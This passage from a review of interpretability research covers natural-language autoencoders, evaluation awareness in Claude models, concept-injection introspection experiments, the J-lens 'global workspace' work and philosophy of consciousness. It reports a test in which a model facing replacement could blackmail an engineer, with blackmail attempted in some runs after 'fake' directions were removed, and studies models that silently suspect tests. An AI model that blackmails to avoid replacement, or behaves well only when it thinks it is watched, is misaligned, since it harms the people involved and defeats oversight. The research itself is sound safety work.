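The developers advise people to look for recurring themes in the explanations and to be wary of individual claims. They found that a claim in the explanation of a text's last token was more likely to be true if it had also appeared in the explanations of the tokens just before. This advice is sensible, but the repetitions aren't independent. Neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, and the same verbaliser describes them all, so it may also repeat a mistake. The finding covers only claims about the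 text, which a user can check by reading it. Anthropic recommends using other methods to corroborate claims about the model's reasoning.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem is more basic than false details. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs a text that identifies it, but the text doesn't have to explain what the activation does in the model. In their example, an explanation describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first description may be enough to identify the state. If so, the reconstruction would be just as good if the second were deleted or replaced with a false statement about the state's purpose.

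They contrast this with an experiment that asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers thought the model first represented Texas and then used that representation to find Austin. When the researchers replaced the supposed Texas representation with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The experiment tested a prediction that would probably have failed if the representation had played some other role, whereas a reconstruction score tests no such prediction.

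Šekrst and Geld accept that words about a state's role affect the reconstruction, as "mouse" and "penalty" did. But they point out that such words raise the score only by moving the vector closer to the original, and false wording that moved it equally close would score equally well. In both experiments, the model's behaviour supported the explanation, and the reconstruction score did not.

Denamganaï tested how well a reconstructor can tell true explanations from false ones, using a released NLA for the model Qwen2.5-7B and activations from 40 real conversations. Denamganaï ran the reconstructor on each candidate explanation and measured the angle between the result and the real activation. The NLA's own explanation of each conversation was compared with eight explanations of other conversations, and it gave the closer match in all 320 comparisons. It was then compared with copies of itself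 in which another model had changed a single claim, for instance by replacing trademark law with copyright law as the subject of the user's question. The original gave the closer match in only 60.2 per cent of these comparisons. With a standard error of 6.7 percentage points across 35 conversations, this is about one and a half standard errors above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Geometry explains why a false claim barely increases the reconstruction error. The reconstruction misses the real activation by about 22 degrees, and changing one word moves it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to this error. Similarly, someone who stands 22 metres from a target and steps 1.6 metres to the side is then √(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 metres away, only 6 centimetres further. Denamganaï measured an average increase of 0.06 degrees for explanations with one changed claim. Light paraphrases that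 kept every claim increased the error by 1.78 degrees, so a false explanation in the original words gave a closer reconstruction than an equivalent explanation in new words.

The test assumes that the NLA's original explanation is true, but Lek and colleagues found that about 93 per cent of the claims from the released NLA for this model had no support in the source text. Many of the edits may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, and even a perfect judge of truth would then have had no reason to prefer the original. A fairer test would change only claims already checked against the conversation. The changed claims were also all about the conversation, so the result does not show how well an NLA does on claims about the model's plans or intentions.

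Better evidence for the objection comes from an experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï summarises. They trained two NLAs for the same Qwen model, changing only the warm-start texts, which were normal descriptions for the first NLA and implausible ones for the second. At the end of training, the two had nearly the same reconstruction score (an FVE of 0.70 for the first and 0.68 for the second), but a language model judged 7.6 per cent of the first NLA's claims plausible and only 0.7 per cent of the second's. Reinforcement learning had also reduced the first NLA's share of plausible claims, which was 21 per cent after the warm start.

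Anurin, whose work Denamganaï also describes, found that one model's reconstructor could still use another model's explanations, though this lost 20 to 60 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning. The explanations probably wouldn't transfer this well if they consisted mostly of facts about the inner workings of the model that produced them. Anurin concludes that they are largely summaries of the preceding text. A rough summary is enough to tell one conversation from another, so the 320 wins don't show that the explanations contain anything that isn't in the conversation.

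### Whether the model suspects a test

The most important use of NLAs so far has been to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, the test shows little about how it would behave otherwise. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and didn't mention any suspicion of a test. But the NLA explanation of one activation read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

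To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had a language model read the explanation for each. They counted the model under test as aware if at least one of the 50 explanations referred to a test. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 was aware by this measure in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although it never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1 per cent in ordinary conversations with users.

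Nobody can observe directly whether the model suspects a test, so the developers changed things that ought to affect its suspicion and checked whether the measure followed:

- **Tests against real use.** The measure exceeded 5 per cent on ten of sixteen tests. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced any suspicion. Two of 50 coding sessions by Anthropic's staff counted as aware, and both were about designing tests.
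- **Steering.** The developers computed a vector from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was undergoing a test and a matched prompt. On all six tests they tried, adding the vector raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more natural. For example, a multiple-choice question about a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

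These results make it unlikely that the verbaliser mentions tests at random. As the developers say, the percentages mean little because they depend on the number of tokens. If one explanation in 200 mentioned a test by mistake, 22 per cent of transcripts with 50 explanations would contain at least one mistake. The low figure for ordinary conversations shows that mistakes are rarer there, but they could be more common in transcripts that resemble an exam. The measure can also be too low, as on the blackmail test, where it showed less awareness than the model expressed openly.

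The content of the state is harder to establish. Šekrst and Geld argue that all three manipulations would have the same effect on a state that represented the artificiality of a prompt or the format of a benchmark. Some of the examples support them, such as an explanation that described the text as "Consistent with swebench task format" and was counted as aware. A state could represent that format without representing that the model is being tested. The steering experiment is also somewhat circular, because the developers added a vector derived from a prompt about testing, and the verbaliser then found testing in the altered activations.

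An experiment could separate the two readings by presenting the same benchmark question in the same format, once in a plain test and once in a message from a student who explains where it comes from. The measure should fall in the student's message if the state represents being tested, and stay about the same if it represents the format. Researchers could also edit the state and check whether the model starts to behave as it does when it takes the situation to be real. That change would show that the state plays the role the explanation gives it, but not whether the state is a belief.

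### Proposals for better explanations

Šekrst and Geld think that the developers' advice to corroborate explanations is hardest to follow where it matters most. Researchers can search training data for the cause of a language switch, but they have no independent record for checking a claim that a model suspects or conceals something. Šekrst and Geld propose that an NLA's output should separate statements that identify an activation from statements about its role, and mark the second kind as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. The "mouse" experiment provides an easy way to test them. If editing a statement doesn't change the reconstruction, the reconstruction score never supported that statement. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the statement predicts. Šekrst and Geld also want every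 NLA to come with its rate of false claims about the text, as a minimum estimate of how often it is wrong about the model's processing. That second rate could be higher or lower, though, so the first is only a rough guide.

Lek and colleagues want to change the training. They show that reconstruction can fail to reward a true and informative statement. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and an explanation correctly rules out the last two. The reconstructor must produce a single vector of length 1. If it chooses (1, 0), the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Every other choice also averages 2, with or without the explanation, so the explanation doesn't improve the verbaliser's score.

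Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, from which it must remove the noise. If the noisy copy is about equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), the explanation now helps by excluding (0, 1). In tests on three open models, explanations became nearly as useful as with ordinary training, with a smaller increase in false claims and fewer writing defects. Lek and colleagues accept that the new reward may still favour unsupported statements, because it also depends on how well a text predicts the activation.

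Denamganaï proposes rewarding the NLA during training for ranking a true explanation above an equally specific false one. This would require explanations known to be true. They are easy to obtain for claims about a conversation, but an NLA trained only on those might get better at describing what the model has read without getting better at describing what the model is doing with that information.

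To test claims about the model itself, Denamganaï suggests creating the internal state deliberately. A researcher could steer a model in two different ways while it reads the same conversation, then try to match two explanations to the two states. Anyone with only the conversation would be right half the time, so a better result would have to come from the activations. The researcher would also have to confirm by some other method that the steering had produced the intended state, and that the steered activations weren't too unlike those the verbaliser had learned to describe.

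## Models that report on their own activations

Denamganaï suggested deliberately creating an internal state, then checking whether a description of the activations identifies it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) does something similar without a separately trained verbaliser. He changes a model's activations and asks the model whether it notices anything. If the model can report the change, the state is available to the model itself and not only to an outside decoder.

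### Adding a concept and asking about it

To get a vector for a known concept, such as dust, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust", recorded the activation just before the answer, and subtracted the average activation for other words. A trial then has three steps:

1. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations.
2. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
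3. From just before this question until the end of the answer, add the vector *v* to the activations at one layer, so that *h* becomes *h* + *αv*, where *α* is the strength.

An answer counts as a success if it is coherent and says yes before naming the right concept. The order matters because an added "dust" vector tends to make a model write about dust, and the model could then infer from its own words that something had happened.

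Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey used the injection strength and layer that worked best, so this figure is closer to a maximum than to a typical rate. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the network. Without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. If the true false-alarm rate were 3 per cent, 100 trials would produce no false alarms only about 5 per cent of the time.

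In one failed trial, with the "ocean" vector added, the model wrote that it detected no injected thought, and then that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. The concept had affected the model's output but not its report about whether a thought had been injected. At higher strengths, the model often wrote about the concept instead of answering the question.

### Noticing a change and identifying it

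The vectors might make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey therefore added them while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. The vector might also make the model more likely to mention dust, with claiming to detect a thought being the easiest way to do so. In a variant of the prompt, the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

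These controls make it likely that the model detects something unusual, but not that it detects what the state is about. Random vectors also produced detections, but only when they were larger, and then in only 9 of 100 trials. At a suitable strength, the negatives of the concept vectors worked about as well as the originals. In both cases, the words the model reported noticing followed no discernible pattern. A mechanism that compares activations with what is normal in the context could explain these results. Once such a mechanism has led the model to report a detection, the model needs no further insight to name the concept, because the vector already pushes it to talk about that concept.

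*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) defends a similar view, as its title indicates. It includes a third-person condition, in which a model reads a transcript and judges whether the model in the transcript received an injection. If injections produced yes answers in this condition too, the model's answers in the original experiment might not be specifically about itself.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the basic effect in the open model Qwen-32B and in two larger models. It added the vector only while the model processed the first turn, so the answer had to depend on stored traces of the injection. It also cites work in which models couldn't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matched change to their input. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald investigated whether the injection makes the input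 text seem unlikely, leading the model to infer that something is wrong. Similarly, a person who can't make sense of a page can infer that they are tired without observing the tiredness directly.

Training improves the results. Rivera and Africa, whose work the same paper describes, fine-tuned models to detect up to 95.5 per cent of injections and to name 71.2 per cent of concepts they hadn't been trained on, with no false alarms. So a model can learn to report which concept was injected, as well as that something changed. But the training may also build a new decoder inside the model. If it does, the result doesn't show that the model had access to the state before training.

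Another of Lindsey's experiments gives better evidence that an untrained report can depend on content. The experimenter writes the model's reply to a sentence, using a single unrelated word such as "bread", and then asks whether the model meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally answers that the word was an accident. If the experimenter adds the "bread" vector to the activations for the earlier sentence, the model more often answers that the word was intended. The vector for an unrelated word has less effect, and adding the "bread" vector only after the reply doesn't have a similar effect. The answer therefore depends on the model's earlier state, including what that state was about. The model's answer also includes a made-up reason for having thought of bread, so a report can identify the concept correctly but be wrong about how it came to mind.

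Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The model's report must be accurate, the state it describes must cause it, and that causal link must not run through the model's own output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state as a state, such as "a thought about bread" and not just "bread". He says that his experiments provide only indirect evidence that the fourth condition is met.

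### Words a model is ready to say

Lindsey's experiments don't explain why a model can report some of its states and not others. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar arrangement in Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's developers, explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that some of this analysis responds to their questions.

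They began by looking for states that a model could put into words. Let *h* be an activation at some layer and *z* the final-layer activation at the same or a later token. A small change in *h* causes a change in *z*, which backpropagation can calculate. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts:

*J* = average of ∂*z*/∂*h*

They then used *J* to skip the remaining layers. Multiplying *h* by *J*, rescaling the result and applying the model's final step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. They call this the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

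The averaging removes effects peculiar to one text. Suppose that raising one number in the activation by 1 changes the score for "moon" by 3, 1 and 2 in three texts, while raising another by 1 changes it by 6, −3 and −3. The averages are 2 and 0, so only the first number counts as a general readiness to say "moon".

The lens assigns each token a direction in activation space. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive coefficients. The directions predict the model's output, as expected, since they were chosen for their effect on it. More surprisingly, the model also uses them for reasoning that doesn't appear in its output.

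### Swapping the spider for an ant

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged, which changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that involve a similar unspoken step, swaps like this made the expected new answer the model's first choice 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5.

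Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the model used the animal before it had computed the number of legs, and it is evidence against the idea that the "spider" direction worked only because it contains a trace of "8".

A workspace should also make one state available for many purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 did at double strength. Most failures came when the lens had barely shown the original concept, so either the model doesn't use the J-space for these concepts or single-word directions capture them badly.

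The J-space accounts for little of an activation's size. Gurnee and colleagues divided concept vectors like Lindsey's into a part inside the J-space, which held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. They asked the model to think of a sport, for example, and replaced one part of that sport's vector with the matching part of another sport's, scaling both parts to the same size. Swapping the J-space part brought the new sport into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. An energetic description based on the activation's size would therefore mostly describe the part that the model can't report.

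Some behaviour doesn't depend on the J-space. The researchers showed the model Spanish passages and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while it read a question about them. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could tell when the passage contained a French sentence. The network evidently used information about the language that it couldn't report. This resembles blindsight, though here the experimenters caused the mismatch.

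The workspace result also suggests an explanation for some false alarms. When Gurnee and colleagues injected nothing but made the model begin its answer by claiming to detect a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant". The lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was reading the question. When they added the "lightning" direction there instead, the model reported lightning, but didn't mention it earlier in its answer. A model that wrongly claims to detect an injected thought about elephants may be right that its activations contain something about elephants and wrong only about where it came from.

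Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found the brain's workspace in a language model. The brain's workspace relies on loops of activity, whereas a language model passes information through its layers in one direction. According to the theory, the brain's workspace also relies on separate processes that compete for entry, and they found no clearly separate processes in the model. They consider the lens incomplete because it can identify only concepts with single-token names, and they can't make sense of some of its readouts.

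### From content to belief

The philosopher David Chalmers has argued for propositional interpretability, which would describe an AI system by its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside. Attributing that belief to a system requires finding a state whose content is the complete proposition, not just heat, and showing that the system treats the proposition as true rather than wanting it, imagining it or wondering about it.

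The J-lens gives a list of words, not complete propositions. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" could produce the same list, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are connected. The list also doesn't show the model's attitude towards what the words describe. In the blackmail test, also used in the work on verbalisers, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 was reading the prompt. The model could have believed the scenario was fake, or only considered the possibility.

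An intervention gives some evidence about whether the model believed the scenario was a test. When the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and similar words, the share of runs in which the model's written reasoning called the scenario a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none of 180. Either a belief that the scenario is a test or a looser association with fiction that makes the model more cautious would explain the change in behaviour. In most of the runs without these directions, the model still refused, usually because it considered blackmail wrong, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on recognising a test. The verbalisers' measure of test awareness lacked an experiment of this kind.

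We also expect a belief to guide a system's behaviour whenever the belief is relevant, so it is hard to say what the model believed about the Spanish passage after the swap. Its answers suggest that it believed the passage was French, but its continuation suggests that it didn't. People can also say one thing and act on another, so the mismatch isn't proof that the model has no beliefs. But someone who looked only at the J-space would confidently attribute to the model a belief that its continuation contradicts.

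Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board state only to predict moves, so there is little to distinguish believing that a square is black from merely supposing it.

### Access without a verdict on experience

The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. Information is access-conscious if a system can use it for reasoning, reporting and deliberately controlling its actions. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste lemon.

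The experiments concern access. Lindsey says that his results could arguably be evidence of a form of access consciousness but don't bear directly on phenomenal consciousness, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on how the two are related. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the work, likewise concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

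One of the workspace experiments seems to bear more directly on experience. Gurnee and colleagues asked models to narrate their stream of consciousness and removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token in some of the middle layers. The models still wrote fluently about their own processing, but in a detached and mechanical way. Control changes of similar size left the style almost unchanged. One might conclude that the intervention removed an experience.

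However, the same thing happened when the models described the feelings of a person who had just opened a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The intervention couldn't have removed that person's experience. The simplest explanation is that the J-space contains concepts that models need to write about any experience, including their own. If a model did have experiences, the experiment couldn't distinguish losing them from losing the means to describe them.

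### Whether the contents would match

If we knew that a system had experiences, we might hope to learn what it was experiencing from the content of its activations. Many researchers have hoped to do this with brains. *Are There Neural Correlates of Consciousness?* (Noë and Thompson, 2004) calls the underlying assumption the matching-content doctrine. It holds that for every visual experience there is a minimal neural system whose activity is enough to produce the experience and whose content is the same as the experience's content.

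The best evidence for the doctrine comes from binocular rivalry. If one eye is shown a butterfly and the other a sunburst, a person sees the two alternate every few seconds, although neither picture changes. Researchers trained monkeys to report which picture they saw and recorded from cells that responded more strongly to one of the two. In two areas of the temporal cortex, the activity of 90 per cent of the cells changed with the monkey's report. In area MT, in a similar experiment with moving stripes, only 22 per cent of the cells changed with the report, and half of these fired when the monkey reported the direction they normally responded to less.

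Noë and Thompson accept these correlations but distinguish agreement from a match. A photograph of birds crossing a blue sky agrees with the sentence "several birds are flying across a blue sky", but the photograph also shows the exact shade of blue and how the birds are arranged, so their contents don't match. Similarly, a cell that fires for butterflies agrees with the monkey's experience. But the monkey sees the butterfly against a background and at a certain place relative to its own body, and the cell's response includes neither.

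This distinction applies at least as much to the J-lens. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "orange" and sometimes "lemon". These words would fit if the model were imagining an orange, but we couldn't tell from them whether the orange was whole or peeled, or whether the model was having anything like a mental image.

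Noë and Thompson also make a stronger claim, that neural systems as researchers usually describe them couldn't match an experience. They argue that an experience presents things from a point of view, and neurons don't have one. This argument is less convincing, because a photograph shows a street from a particular corner without seeing anything. They could reply that it does so only for someone looking at it. Then the neural state would also need a user, and the rest of the animal is an obvious candidate. This fits their observation that a visual cell's response can depend on the animal's posture, attention and task, so one can't establish its content while ignoring the animal.

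### Experience as an organisation of energy

If we can't learn what an experience is like from neural content, perhaps we can learn it from another description of the brain. Freeman thought that bursts of energy were the objective side of mental images. In *Consciousness as a Physical Process Caused by the Organization of Energy*, Pepperell (2018) proposes that experience depends on how the brain organises its energy. His proposal doesn't use what the brain's states are about.

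The amount of energy the brain uses isn't enough to explain experience. During non-REM sleep, the brain uses about 85 per cent as much energy as it does when awake, yet some patients have minimal consciousness at 42 per cent of the healthy level. Ketamine can make people unresponsive while raising the brain's energy use.

Measures of organisation do better. In one method, researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain, record the electrical response, convert it into zeros and ones, and measure how far a computer can compress it. A sequence like 0101010101 compresses well because it is "01" repeated five times, while an irregular sequence compresses poorly. Responses that are both widespread and hard to compress are associated with higher levels of consciousness.

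Pepperell explains this by describing energy, force and work as "actualized differences" of motion and tension. He thinks there is something it is like, from the inside, for any physical system to undergo such differences, even a rope under tension. But he doesn't consider the rope conscious, because he thinks consciousness also requires a complex organisation with feedback, in which parts of the brain affect one another in loops. He compares this to pointing a video camera at the screen that shows its picture, which produces intricate patterns.

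The step from tension to "something it is like" lacks support. We can observe that a taut rope differs physically from a slack one, but not that the difference is like anything for the rope. Philosophers commonly use this phrase to say what consciousness is, so Pepperell also needs to explain what a rope could have that fits the phrase but falls short of consciousness.

The magnetic-pulse experiments don't show that the energy itself matters, rather than the organisation. Pepperell argues that instruments detect voltages and energy use in the brain, never information. That is true, but a voltmeter connected to a pocket calculator also detects only voltages, and the calculator still adds. The compression measure also reveals little about which experience a person is having, since someone looking at red and someone looking at green could get the same score. A more detailed description of the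 energy would distinguish the two people, but it wouldn't explain why one pattern goes with red.

### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its function, including its causes and its effects on other states and behaviour. On this view, the brain's feedback loops matter because of what they enable it to do, and a system made of other materials could do the same. A functionalist can accept all of Pepperell's measurements and treat energy as what powers the process.

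If functionalism about experience is true, the distinction between access and experience matters less, because sufficiently rich access may be all there is to experience. The results on the J-space would then be evidence about experience too, though not conclusive evidence, because functionalists disagree about which functions are required. A functionalist who thinks the workspace must have feedback loops could point out that a language model has none within a single pass through its layers, and one who requires a system to represent its own states as states would want direct evidence for Lindsey's fourth criterion.

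Pepperell and the functionalist could disagree even about two copies of one model that run on computers that use energy in very different ways but calculate exactly the same activations. Both copies would have the same J-space and give the same answer when asked about an injected thought. For the functionalist, they would also have the same experiences, if any. On Pepperell's account, one could have experiences and the other not, because he denies that the abstract difference between 0 and 1 is the same as a physical difference between two states. Experiments that change activations and record a model's answers can't settle this, since the results would be the same on either view.
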